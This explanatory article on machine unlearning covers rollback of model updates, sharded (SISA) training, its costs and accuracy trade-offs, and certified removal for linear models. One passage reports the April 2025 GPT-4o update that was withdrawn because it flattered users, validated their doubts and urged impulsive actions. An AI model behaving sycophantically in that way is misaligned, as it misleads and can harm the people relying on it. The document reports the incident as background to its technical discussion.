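# Exact Machine Unlearning by Sharded Training as a Template for Reversible Model Updates

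## What it means to undo one update to a trained model

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. Most of the research began with privacy. If a person withdraws consent, a company that trained a model on that person's records has to remove the records from its database and their effect from the model. Operators who keep training a model after its release can face the same problem on a larger scale. An update, meaning any change an operator makes to a deployed model by training it on new data, may turn out months later to rest on data the operator had no right to use, or to have made the model worse in a way nobody noticed. The operator then wants to remove that update while keeping the others.

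Sharded training (SISA), the best-known design for clean removal, splits the training data among separate models, so that removing an item means retraining only one of them. SISA was designed to remove individual records from a dataset. Undoing one update in a sequence is harder, mostly because each update starts from the result of the one before.

### How training changes a model

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and a large language model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on a small batch of examples and computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise for a slight increase in each weight. Gradient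 descent moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by a small amount that depends on the step size (or learning rate), and then repeats the process with the next batch.

Fine-tuning continues training from existing weights, usually on a much smaller dataset. Chatbot updates are largely fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It fine-tunes a base model on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

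A checkpoint is a saved state of the model. The weights alone are enough to run the model, but to resume training as if it had never stopped, the operator also needs the state of the optimizer, the part of the program that uses gradients to change the weights. Many optimizers keep running averages of past gradients. Adam, a very common one, keeps two extra numbers for every weight, so a full checkpoint can be about three times the size of the weights.

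### Rollback and selective removal

The simplest way to undo an update is a rollback, in which the operator restores a saved earlier version of the whole model. This also loses every later update. Selective removal takes out one update, or some of its data, and keeps the updates before and after it. Companies routinely roll models back, but selective removal is much harder. The difference is easy to miss when the bad update is the latest one, because there are no later updates to lose.

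In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. It had begun the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to soften the effect. On Monday they started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

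In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the fault to putting too much weight on short-term user feedback. Its longer account explained that the update had combined several candidate improvements, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem when combined. The rollback removed all of these changes, along with any benefits they had brought. It did not remove any later updates, because none had followed.

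Rollback can also be automatic. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a large language model manages the repeated fine-tuning of small ones. When a new version scores lower than the last, the system goes back to the previous dataset and settings. If the model is already in service, the new version must also get no more than two questions wrong from a set that the old version answered correctly. On CLINC150, a dataset of requests that the model must sort by what the user wants, the first retraining raised accuracy from 84.9% to 99.3%. The second lowered it to 98.5%, and the system reverted to the first.

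Atreja and colleagues train every new version from the base model on the whole current dataset, rather than continuing from the previous fine-tuned version. They chose this so that reverting to an old dataset would restore the old behaviour without having to untangle successive updates. It also makes selective removal simple, at least for the weights, because an operator can delete the unwanted examples from the dataset and train again. But these models are small, and a training run takes two to five minutes for one family and ten to thirty minutes for the other. Few operators of large models could retrain from the base model after every complaint.

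At the other extreme is Cursor, which makes a programming tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its Composer model on users' reactions. Daily Dose of DS dates the practice to March 2026. In each cycle, Cursor collects interactions with the current version, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the weights and runs a set of evaluations. If these show no significant regression, it releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours. OpenAI took roughly three days, from the end of the rollout to the start of the rollback, to act on a fault that was plain to many users. In three days, Cursor at its fastest pace could release about fourteen more versions, and a rollback would discard them all.

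Customers of the large laboratories mostly experience updates as version changes. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer both pinned versions, which stay fixed, and aliases, which are names the company can point at a newer model. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) compares the two. A customer can therefore undo an update by requesting the older version by name, if it is still available. It may not be, according to tianpan.co's *Model Rollback Velocity* (2026), and pinned versions also expire. GPT-4o is due to shut down in January 2027 (Digital Matters, *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22*, 2026).

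Some events that sound like rollbacks did not involve restoring old weights. In September 2026, OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 before its launch over security worries, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. In August 2025, Anthropic reversed a change to the software that runs Claude Opus 4.1, after 56.5 hours in which some answers were worse than usual, but the weights had stayed the same throughout. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, adds that Anthropic has said it does not alter released weights without changing the version number. That policy makes it easy to tell which version one is using, but it does not provide a way to remove an update from the middle of a series.

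### Why subtracting the update fails

An operator cannot correctly undo an update by recording how much it changed every weight and later subtracting those changes. An example with a single weight shows why.

Suppose a weight w starts at 0 and the loss is (w − a)²/2, where a is the value that best fits the training data. The gradient is w − a, so with a step size of 0.5, each update moves w halfway towards a.

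- Update A has a = 4 and moves w from 0 to 2, a change of 2.
- Update B has a = 10 and moves w from 2 to 6, a change of 4.

Subtracting A's change from the final value gives 6 − 2 = 4. Training on B alone, from 0, gives 5.

The discrepancy arises because B's update depended on A's. B moved w by 4 because A had already brought it to 2; starting from 0, B would have moved it by 5. B's step therefore halved A's effect on w, so only 1 of A's 2 units was left in the final value, and subtracting 2 removed too much.

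In this example, an operator who knew the rule could undo A exactly by subtracting half of its change. Neural networks have no such constant fraction. How much of an earlier change remains after a later step depends on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, which differs between directions and between batches. The optimizer's state adds another source of error. Suppose the optimizer uses momentum, adding 0.9 times the previous gradient to the current one. A still moves w to 2. B's own gradient at that point is −8, and momentum adds −3.6 from A's gradient, so the step moves w by 5.8, to 7.8. Subtracting A's change now leaves 5.8, which is too high, whereas the same subtraction without momentum gave a result that was too low.

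Once a model has taken a step on an example, all its later steps depend implicitly on that example. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced SISA, lists this dependence among the main reasons unlearning is hard.

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) nevertheless proposed subtraction in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, calling it amnesiac unlearning. During training, the model's owner records which examples went into each batch and how that batch changed the weights. When a removal request arrives, the owner subtracts the changes made by every batch that contained the data. The paper acknowledges that undoing the second of three batches doesn't give the same result as training on only the first and third, because the third update would have been different without the second. It argues that the difference stays small as long as few batches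 are removed.

The experiments give that case some support. Graves and colleagues trained an image classifier and attacked it with membership inference, a technique for guessing whether a given example was in the training data. The attack identified 97% of the target examples before removal and none immediately afterwards. Continued training without those examples, by comparison, took three passes through the data to reduce the attack's success rate to zero. Accuracy changed little when the removed batches made up 1% or less of the total. Beyond that it dropped quickly, though a little further training restored it.

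None of this shows that the model matches one trained without the data. As the paper itself points out, a failed attack does not measure how much information remains. Further training that restores accuracy also may not restore the weights. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) classifies the method as imperfect and without guarantees, which seems fair. The method is also poorly suited to undoing a whole update. It works best when removing a few scattered batches, but an update is a long unbroken run of batches that would all have to be removed at once.

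### The model that would have existed

The right answer in the one-weight example was 5 because training on B alone produces that weight. A model trained only on the remaining data is the counterfactual model, the one that would exist if the operator had never used the removed data.

Two training runs of a neural network on identical data, though, normally end with different weights. The starting weights and the batches are chosen at random, and when many processors share the work, the order in which they finish can also affect the result. If removal had to reproduce one particular set of weights, even retraining from scratch without the removed data would usually fail.

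*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) defines deletion by comparing two probability distributions over models. The first gives the probability of each model that training could produce on the dataset without item i. The second gives the probability of each model that could result from training on the full dataset and then applying the removal procedure. The procedure counts as deletion if the two distributions are identical for every dataset and every item. Bourtoule and colleagues use essentially the same standard, and researchers now call a removal that meets it exact unlearning.

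The one-weight example illustrates the definition. Let w start at −1 or +1 with equal probability. Training on B alone then ends at 4.5 or 5.5, also with equal probability. A removal procedure is exact if it ends at each of these values half of the time, so a procedure that always returns their average, 5, is not exact.

Exactness is a property of the unlearning procedure and cannot be verified by inspecting a single finished model, because training data and weights do not correspond one to one. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore offer the training algorithm as evidence of removal, since it guarantees the result if the operator has implemented it correctly. Ginart and colleagues count any records kept to make removal easier as part of the model, so a procedure that removes an item from the weights but leaves it in those records does not meet the definition.

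### Where the idea came from

The legal pressure came first. In 2014 the European Union's highest court affirmed a right to be forgotten in search results, and Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations* reports that Google removed more than 170,000 links that October. Under the right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must, in certain circumstances, erase a person's data without undue delay when that person asks. Whether this duty extends to a model trained on the data is a matter of interpretation. Ginart and colleagues cite legal scholars who thought that continued use of such a model could be illegal on some readings, and who doubted that the right could be fully honoured in AI systems.

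Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. Their method works on models that an algorithm can compute from sums over the training data. An average is the simplest case. If the total and the count are stored, a number can be forgotten by subtracting it from the total, reducing the count by one and dividing again. The numbers 4 and 10 have a total of 14, and forgetting the 4 leaves an average of exactly 10. Subtraction works because each number adds to the total independently of the others, which is not true of training examples in gradient descent. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly write that the approach is sound when the learning algorithm's computations on the data are fixed in advance. In a deep network, each computation depends on the results of earlier ones, so the error can grow without bound unless the number of steps is small.

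Ginart and colleagues took up the subject after UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people, emailed researchers to say that some participants no longer wanted their data used. They start by observing that every learning algorithm already supports exact deletion, since one can always retrain without the data, but a way to do it with less computation was missing.

Their test case was k-means clustering, a method that sorts data points into k groups and describes each group by its centre, the average of its members. One of their two algorithms rounds the centres to a grid at every iteration. Removing one point from a large group shifts the average so little that the rounded centre usually stays the same. The algorithm checks this against its saved records and retrains from scratch only if some centre would have been different. Across six datasets, the two algorithms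 handled deletions on average more than 100 times faster than the standard method, with groups of similar quality.

Rounding of this sort is one of four design principles that the paper recommends. Another is linearity, which Cao and Yang's sums rely on. A third is laziness, which means putting off computation until someone queries the model. The last is modularity, which means letting each part of a model depend on only part of the data, as in SISA. All four reduce the computation needed for deletion by limiting or postponing a data point's effects, and all require the designer to think about deletion before training begins.

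### Twenty updates and a fault in the seventh

That early work dealt mainly with individual records in a large dataset. Suppose instead that an operator must withdraw a whole update, the seventh of twenty applied to a model in sequence. Each update started from the weights that the previous one left, and the operator kept a full checkpoint after each.

A rollback to the sixth checkpoint removes the seventh update completely, but it also removes updates eight to twenty. Adding the recorded changes from those thirteen updates to the sixth checkpoint gives the same result as subtracting the seventh change from the final weights. In the one-weight example, that result is 0 + 4 = 4, but the right answer is 5.

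The counterfactual model is the one that updates one to six and eight to twenty would have produced. A dependable way to produce it is to restore the sixth checkpoint and its optimizer state, then repeat the training for updates eight to twenty. The result meets the definition of exact unlearning, but removing one update requires the computation of thirteen. The method also assumes that the later training data would have been the same without the seventh update. In a loop like Cursor's, the data would have been different, since users' reactions to the seventh version supplied the data for the eighth.

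The reason for removing the seventh update determines how exact the removal has to be. If people have withdrawn consent for the data behind it, any remaining influence could matter. If the update only made the model less accurate, restoring the accuracy may be enough for the operator. Bourtoule and colleagues excluded poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, from their study because repairing the damage is a much weaker requirement than producing a model that could have been trained without the data.

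## The case for retraining only the part that saw the data

Removing the seventh of twenty updates took a lot of computation because the thirteen later ones all started from weights that the seventh had changed. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) avoids this by training separate models that never exchange anything, so each example can influence only one of them. Bourtoule and colleagues released the design in 2019 and published it in 2021, and *CLUE* (2026) calls it the first exact unlearning framework for deep neural networks.

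Bourtoule and colleagues start from the crudest method, retraining the whole model without the data. Anyone can see why this works, including a regulator with no training in machine learning or the person who withdrew consent, but it is slow. They wanted an equally strong guarantee that is still easy to understand but takes much less computation. In return, they accept more storage and, on some tasks, a less accurate model.

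### Training and removal, step by step

Before training, the operator randomly divides the examples into S shards of equal size, with each example in exactly one shard. The operator then trains a separate model, called a constituent model, on each shard.

SISA's constituent models share no gradients. The code Bourtoule and colleagues published trains a single shard per run, and the user runs it once for each shard. Ordinary distributed training also divides the data among many processors, but the processors pool their gradients at every step, so every example affects every copy of the weights.

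Within each shard, the operator divides the data again into R slices. The operator starts training a model from random weights, using only slice 1, and saves the result. Training then continues on slices 1 and 2 together, followed by another save, and so on until the model has trained on all R slices. The finished system returns the most common answer among its constituent models.

*Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot, 2020) uses the example of a million data points divided into ten shards. Suppose each shard has five slices, and someone asks the operator to remove a record in slice 3 of shard 7.

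1. The operator looks up which shard and slice hold the record, and deletes it from the stored data.
2. The operator loads the state of model 7 saved after slice 2, the last one from before the model saw the record.
3. Training resumes from there on slices 1 to 3 without the record, then on slices 1 to 4, then on all five. The new saved states replace the old ones, which the record had influenced.
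4. The new model 7 takes its place in the vote. The other nine models stay as they were.

Even without the slices, the operator would retrain on 99,999 points instead of 999,999.

The result is exact because nothing that remains has ever depended on the record. Nine of the ten models never saw it, and the tenth restarts from a state that training without the record could equally well have reached, then trains normally on the remaining data. The guarantee is that the result matches SISA training without the record, so it holds even if a single model trained on everything would have been better. It also assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the published models. Gupta, Jung and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that most such guarantees don't cover people who delete their data because of what the published model revealed.

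Slicing works only if the learning algorithm can resume training from where it stopped, as gradient descent can. A decision tree has to be rebuilt for each new slice because every split depends on all the data. Sharding does not have this restriction, and *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that SISA without slices is applicable to every kind of machine learning model, including decision trees.

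The voting rule must also be independent of the training data. An operator could train another model to predict which constituent model is most reliable for each kind of question. But a removed record might have influenced this extra model, and the operator would then have to retrain it too. Bourtoule and colleagues considered this approach and decided that its modest gain in accuracy was not worth the trouble.

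A fixed rule for combining the models' predictions can use more information than a majority vote does. Suppose two models give "cat" a probability of 51% and "dog" 49%, while a third gives "dog" 95%. A majority vote returns "cat", but averaging the probabilities returns "dog", at 64%. The extra information matters more when there are many classes.

Outside classification, even a fixed rule for combining the models' outputs may have to be designed for the task. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) applies SISA to models that estimate the answers to database queries, where a majority vote makes no sense. For counts and sums, the constituent models' answers have to be added together, since each model is trained on only its own part of the data. For models that generate synthetic data, the study pools all their samples.

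### Why a small remaining trace was not enough

Researchers already had ways to limit how much any one record affects a model. The best known is differential privacy. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, no set of possible models is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely.

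Bourtoule and colleagues object that this influence is small but still there. Removing it completely would require ε = 0, and then the model could not learn. Any dataset can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time, so if no single change may affect the distribution of trained models, that distribution is the same for every dataset.

They also rejected certified removal, which adjusts the trained weights and masks the small residue of the removed data with random noise. The method comes with a proven bound on how far the result can differ from training without the data. They objected that this guarantee is again probabilistic, and that any model more complex than a linear one needed features taken either from a differentially private model or from public data, which the guarantee did not cover.

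In a later poster, Bourtoule and colleagues emphasize that people should be able to understand the removal guarantee. They can understand "We retrained without your data," but a bound on a ratio of probabilities is hard to explain to the person whose data it concerns, and a court may not accept it.

The case for retraining only the part that saw the data depends on whether the removal has to be complete. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, place exact and approximate unlearning on one scale. They define unlearning with two tolerances, both of which are zero in the exact case. They say that exact unlearning takes a lot of computation and is often impractical.

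### How much retraining it saves

With one request and S shards, the operator retrains on only one shard's worth of data, an S-fold saving. *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework for Power Transformer Inter-Turn Short-Circuit Fault Localization* (2026) tested this by removing data that failed sensors had corrupted from a model that locates faults in electrical transformers. Retraining was 2.01 times faster with two shards and 3.97 times faster with four, when it took 112 seconds. Removing the bad data also brought accuracy back to nearly 100%.

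Savings shrink when requests accumulate. Suppose the operator collects K requests and handles them together. Each request has a chance of 1/S of falling in any given shard, so a shard escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. With N examples in total, the expected number to retrain on is

N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

where the final K takes off the removed examples themselves.

Purchase, one of the datasets in the study, has 250,000 shopping records. If it is split into 20 shards and the operator handles 8 deletion requests together, each shard has a 0.95^8, or about 66%, chance of containing none of the records to be deleted. The operator therefore retrains on about 34% of the data on average, or roughly 84,000 records, which is about a third of the data needed to retrain a single model once. Handling the requests one at a time would mean retraining on about 100,000 records in total,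 because some shards may be retrained more than once. An operator with a single model who acted on each request immediately would retrain on the whole dataset eight times, using 20 times as much data as one who did the same with shards.

With five slices, slicing reduces the average retraining work by only about a quarter. If training on one slice is one unit of work, the five steps take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, because each step trains on all the slices so far, for a total of 15. Removing a record in slice 5 means repeating only the last step, which takes 5 units, a third of the total. Removing a record in slice 1 means repeating all 15 units. For slices 1 to 5, removal takes 15, 14, 12, 9 and 5 units, an average of 11, or 73% of the total.

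With R slices, slicing reduces the retraining work by a factor of (R + 1)/2 at best. On average, the share of work to repeat is 2/3 + 1/(3R). That share never falls below two thirds, however many slices there are, because the later steps take the most computation and almost every request affects them. Slicing therefore reduces the work by a factor of at most 1.5 on average.

Slicing also requires storing R saved states per constituent model. Bourtoule and colleagues thought the reduction in retraining time was worth the extra storage. When they wrote, cloud companies charged roughly 2 to 6 cents per gigabyte of storage each month, while the cheapest graphics processors rented for 25 to 90 cents an hour.

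Together, the two techniques should reduce retraining on Purchase about 4.5-fold (3 × 1.5), and the reported figure is 4.63. The estimate is rough because when two requests fall in the same shard, training has to restart from the earlier of the two slices, which reduces the benefit of slicing.

The same formula shows when sharding stops saving much work. When K = 3S, the probability that a shard receives no requests is about e^−3, or 5%. Sixty requests spread over 20 shards would thus affect about 95% of the shards, and retraining those takes almost as much work as retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore put the limit of the speed-up at three requests per shard.

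### What the experiments found

The experiments cover tasks of very different difficulty. Purchase has two classes, and a two-layer network is enough for it. SVHN has about 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. ImageNet, the hardest, has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and its model was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network.

"Machine Unlearning" (Bourtoule et al., 2021) compares SISA with two alternatives: a single model that the operator retrains in full after every batch of K requests, and a single model trained on just 1/S of the data. The second takes little computation to retrain and needs retraining only when a request concerns that fraction. SISA required less retraining than the full model and was more accurate than the model trained on a fraction. The higher accuracy is evidence that training on the other shards was not a waste of computation.

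The researchers counted the examples each method had to retrain on because clock times are noisy. They had first checked on a graphics processor that training time grows in proportion to that number. For the main results, they assumed 20 shards and deletion requests that cover 0.003% of each dataset and are spread evenly over it.

| Dataset | Requests | Shards hit on average, of 20 | Saving from sharding alone, by the formula | Reported saving with slicing |
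|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 8 | 6.7 | 3.0-fold | 4.63-fold |
| SVHN | 18 | 12.1 | 1.7-fold | 2.45-fold |
| ImageNet | 39 | 17.3 | 1.2-fold | 1.36-fold |

SISA's savings in the last column differ because the datasets differ in size. The same percentage means 8 requests in one case and 39 in another, while the number of shards stays at 20. The formula does not include task difficulty, so the column is not evidence that SISA saves less on harder tasks. For a single request, ImageNet would get the same 20-fold saving from sharding as Purchase.

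Single requests may also be more typical in practice. Bourtoule and colleagues cite Google's experience with the right to be forgotten, where requests covered about one in a million records. At that rate, an operator would expect one or two requests for a dataset as large as ImageNet. However, the estimate concerns individuals acting separately. If a data supplier withdrew a whole collection whose records had been assigned to shards at random, it would affect every shard at once.

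### Accuracy and small shards

On the simple tasks, SISA lost less than two percentage points of accuracy at these settings. The losses grow with the number of shards. Beyond 20 shards, they exceeded five points even on the simple tasks, because each constituent model had too little data to learn from. Slicing by itself did not reduce accuracy, as long as the total training time stayed the same.

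The loss of accuracy was much larger on ImageNet. The paper gives several easily confused figures for it, all based on top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the right class is among the model's top five predictions. A single ResNet-50 trained on all the data reached 92.87%.

- With 20 shards, 50 slices and 39 requests, the setting that gave the 1.36-fold saving, the loss was 19.45 points.
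- When the constituent models voted by label, the average loss was 16.14 points.
- When the system averaged their probabilities instead, the average loss was 11.77 points.

An operator using SISA on ImageNet at the headline setting would lose the correct label on nearly a fifth of the photographs to save about a quarter of the retraining, which seems a poor trade-off. Averaging the shard models' probabilities recovers a good part of the lost accuracy on a hard task, but made no significant difference on Purchase and SVHN.

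The number of examples per class explains most of this. Twenty shards leave about 6,250 examples of each class per shard in Purchase and about 3,000 in SVHN, but only 64 in ImageNet. When the researchers directly reduced the number of examples per class, accuracy fell. Voting recovers some of the loss, but less than in a typical ensemble, because the constituent models share the same architecture and settings and tend to make similar mistakes.

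The proposed repair is transfer learning, in which every constituent model starts from a base model already trained on other data. Bourtoule and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small pictures in 100 classes. With ten shards, accuracy was about 4 points lower than a single model's for the first guess and less than 1 point lower for the top five. Each shard had at most 60 examples per class, about as few as in the ImageNet experiment, so the base model probably explains the smaller gap. The test does not show that transfer learning would close the gap on ImageNet itself, because the base model would then have to be trained on a different dataset.

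Transfer learning also makes every constituent model depend on the base model, so if any of the base's training data has to be removed, the operator must retrain the base and then every constituent model. Bourtoule and colleagues assume a base trained on public data that nobody will ask to remove, which is close to the dependence on public data that they criticised in certified removal. That assumption is much safer for a collection of research photographs than for the text behind a large language model, which includes much material whose owners never agreed to its use.

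*Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) tested an adapter-based variant of SISA on language tasks, using 5 shards and 16 slices. When the researchers trained it on only a portion of the data, it did worse than with all of the data on every dataset, and much worse than an ordinary language model fine-tuned on the same portion. They suspect that slicing caused this, because the model passes over each small slice several times before it is saved and so overfits to it.

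### Placing likely removals together

Random sharding makes sense if every record is equally likely to be deleted, but it wastes computation if the operator knows which records are more likely to be. Suppose 20 deletion requests arrive, all from the same tenth of the users. With records placed randomly in 20 shards, the operator has to retrain on about 64% of the data on average. If those users' records are all in two shards, the figure is at most 10%. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), a study of how unlearning methods affect fairness, likewise notes that knowing which records are likely to be deleted makes it easy to speed up unlearning methods.

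Bourtoule and colleagues tested this on an imaginary company operating in three countries. One country supplies 10% of the data, but its users are ten times as likely to request removal as those in the largest country, so about half of the expected requests come from it. The researchers sort the records by probability of removal and fill a shard until its expected number of requests reaches a set limit, then start the next. Records that are likely to be removed therefore end up in small shards. On SVHN, this method produced 19 shards of unequal size. They report that it reduced the expected retraining, while accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%.

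The rule itself may not explain the improvement. It makes every shard equally likely to need retraining, so the expected amount of retraining is the same as with random placement in the same number of shards. Putting the likely removals in fewer shards works better. If the country with many requests gets 5 of 20 shards, instead of about half of them, a single request requires retraining on about 4% of the data on average, compared with 5% under random placement. This gain is small and depends on the operator's forecast being right. Grouping similar data together needs no forecast, and *IDSISA* (2026) used it to cut the number of shards affected by 500 removals, spread evenly over the data, from 10 to 8.

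Putting the records most likely to be removed in a few small shards can also be unfair to marginalised groups. Choquette-Choo and colleagues warn that the people most likely to request removal may belong to these groups, perhaps because models already work badly for them. Most of the constituent models would then never learn from their records, and would outvote the ones that did.

Something similar happens without any deliberate grouping. Koch and Soll (2023) found in *No Matter How You Slice It* that unlearning with SISA reduces performance on minority classes, those with few examples. A university lecture on medical imaging, *Intelligent techniques Lecture12*, also describes performance dropping significantly for underrepresented classes however one slices the data, which matters in medicine because the rare class is often the disease.

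Sharding can hurt accuracy most on rare classes because each model sees so few examples of them. A class with 100 examples averages five in each of 20 shards, which is hardly enough to learn from. Combining the models by vote can increase the loss. Suppose that 21 models choose between two answers and make their mistakes independently. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 83% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 17% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy where most models are usually right and lowers it where they are usually wrong. Real models' mistakes are not independent, so the effect is weaker in practice, but it works in the same direction. Because rare classes make up so little of the test data, an average loss of under two points could hide a much larger one for a small group.

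### An update as a shard

SISA assigns records to shards at random because the operator does not know which ones will need to be removed. An operator who wants reversible updates knows the unit of removal in advance and can arrange the shards to match. Standard SISA spreads each class over all the slices, so removing a class means retraining everything. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) instead slices the data by class and keeps a table of where each class is.

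For the twenty updates, this means training a separate constituent model on each one, starting from the same base model. To withdraw the seventh update, the operator drops model 7 from the vote. This requires no retraining, because the other nineteen models are what training without that update would have produced. If only some of the seventh update's data must be removed, the operator retrains model 7 on the rest.

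Treating the updates as slices in a single chain would be closer to how companies work today, but it would save very little work. With equal slices, training on the nineteen remaining updates from the beginning takes 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190 units of work. Starting from the checkpoint after the sixth update skips the first 21 units, so the operator still has to do 89% of the work.

The guarantee carries over too. It follows from how the operator trained the models, so the operator needs to know only which data went into which model. Nobody has to measure what the seventh update did to the weights, the step that made subtraction fail. An outsider still has to trust that the operator followed the procedure. Bourtoule and colleagues explicitly assume an honest operator, though they suggest that authorities could audit the code.

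Isolation is harder to carry over to model updates. When updates are trained in sequence, the eighth builds on what the model learned in the seventh. If each update is a separate shard, it has to start from the base model, and a few thousand examples may produce a weak model unless the base is already good at the task. Twenty updates also mean running twenty models for every answer. *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a general trade-off in sharding, where more shards reduce the expected computation needed to forget data but increase the computation needed to run the system.

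Majority voting may be the biggest obstacle. Models trained on random shards are roughly interchangeable, so it makes sense to count their votes equally, but updates are meant to differ. If only the seventh of twenty updates covers a new tax law, the other nineteen models will outvote the seventh and give the old answer. The operator would need a rule that sends tax questions to the seventh model. If the operator trains that rule on data from the updates instead of writing it by hand, it has to be retrained whenever one of those updates is withdrawn.

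## The case for accepting a small remaining trace

An operator who trained each of twenty updates as its own shard can remove the seventh without leaving a trace. Most operators instead have a single model that all twenty updates have changed, and to meet SISA's standard of zero influence they would have to go back to the sixth checkpoint. They could instead adjust the current weights until the model is close enough to the one they would have had without the seventh update, and accept that a small trace of the removed data remains.

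Exactness may also be stricter than anyone needs. Two training runs on the same data already end with different weights, so an observer can learn almost nothing from a difference much smaller than that variation. Some unlearning methods come with a proof of how small the difference is, but most of those used on large language models are supported only by test results.

### What a certificate promises

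Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define certified removal by comparing two probabilities. Take any set of possible models. Let P be the probability that training on all the data and then removing a record gives a model in that set, and let Q be the probability that training without the record does. The removal is ε-certified if, for every dataset, every record and every set of models,

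e^(−ε) ≤ P/Q ≤ e^ε

When ε = 0, the two probabilities are equal and the removal is exact. A looser version requires P ≤ e^ε·Q + δ, and the same with P and Q exchanged. Here δ is roughly the probability that the bound without δ fails, and experimenters usually set it to 1 in 10,000 or less.

Suppose an observer wants to know whether the operator of a published model trained on a certain record and then removed it, or never had it. By Bayes's rule, seeing the model can multiply the observer's odds that the operator trained on the record by at most e^ε, ignoring δ.

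| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60.0% |

So ε = 0.1 is a strong guarantee, ε = 1 is a moderate one, and ε = 5 is close to none. The same limit covers anything an attacker later does with the model, including further training, whereas passing tests against known attacks gives no such assurance about new ones. For example, if an attack extracts the record from the counterfactual model 1% of the time, then at ε = 1 it succeeds on the certified model at most about 2.7% of the time.

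Differential privacy limits every record's influence during training, so it satisfies this definition without any removal step. Certified removal is a weaker requirement because it lets a record influence the model fully until someone requests its deletion. Guo and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels each new item by looking up the most similar stored one. This classifier is not differentially private, but deleting a stored item removes its influence completely.

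### Correcting a linear model

Guo and colleagues propose a method for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. The training loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and includes a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The penalty ensures that the loss has a single lowest point, which training finds.

At the lowest point the gradients of all the examples, together with the penalty's, cancel out. Taking one example away upsets the balance. The *Newton correction* restores it by moving the weights a distance equal to the missing example's gradient divided by the curvature, which is how fast the gradient of the remaining loss changes as the weights move:

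w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the trained model, Δ is the missing gradient (including its share of the penalty), and H is the curvature. When the model has many weights, H is a matrix called the Hessian.

Suppose the operator trains the one-weight model on two examples, a = 4 and a = 10, without a penalty, until the loss is at its minimum. The weight ends at 7. The first example's gradient there is 7 − 4 = 3, and the curvature of the other example's loss is 1, so the corrected weight is 7 + 3 = 10. Training on the second example alone also gives 10. The correction is exact here because the curvature is the same everywhere, as it is in all least-squares regression.

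In logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer, the curvature of the loss changes as the weights move. The correction therefore leaves the weights slightly away from the lowest point, and the loss on the remaining data still has a small *leftover gradient*. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of this gradient is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)) for n examples whose features have been scaled to length 1 or less. With λ = 0.01 and a million examples, that is about 0.01.

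A model that is close to one retrained without the deleted example can still reveal that it was trained on that example. Suppose each example has a feature that no other example has. The weight on that feature is exactly zero unless the model was trained on the example, so even a tiny nonzero weight shows that it was.

Random noise hides the gradient left over after a removal. Before training, the operator draws a secret random vector b and adds b·w to the loss, which tilts the loss in a random direction. After a removal, the corrected weights only approximately minimize the loss with tilt b, but they exactly minimize the loss with a slightly different tilt, b minus the leftover gradient. If the noise is large compared with the leftover gradient, an observer cannot tell which of the two tilts the operator drew.

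The noise also sets a *budget*, a limit on the sum of the leftover gradients from all removals so far. If each component of b has standard deviation σ, the budget is σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). For δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4. With σ = 10 and ε = 1, the budget is about 2.3, enough for about 230 removals at 0.01 each. When the next removal would exceed the budget, the operator trains a new model from scratch, with new noise. More noise raises the budget but makes the classifier less accurate.

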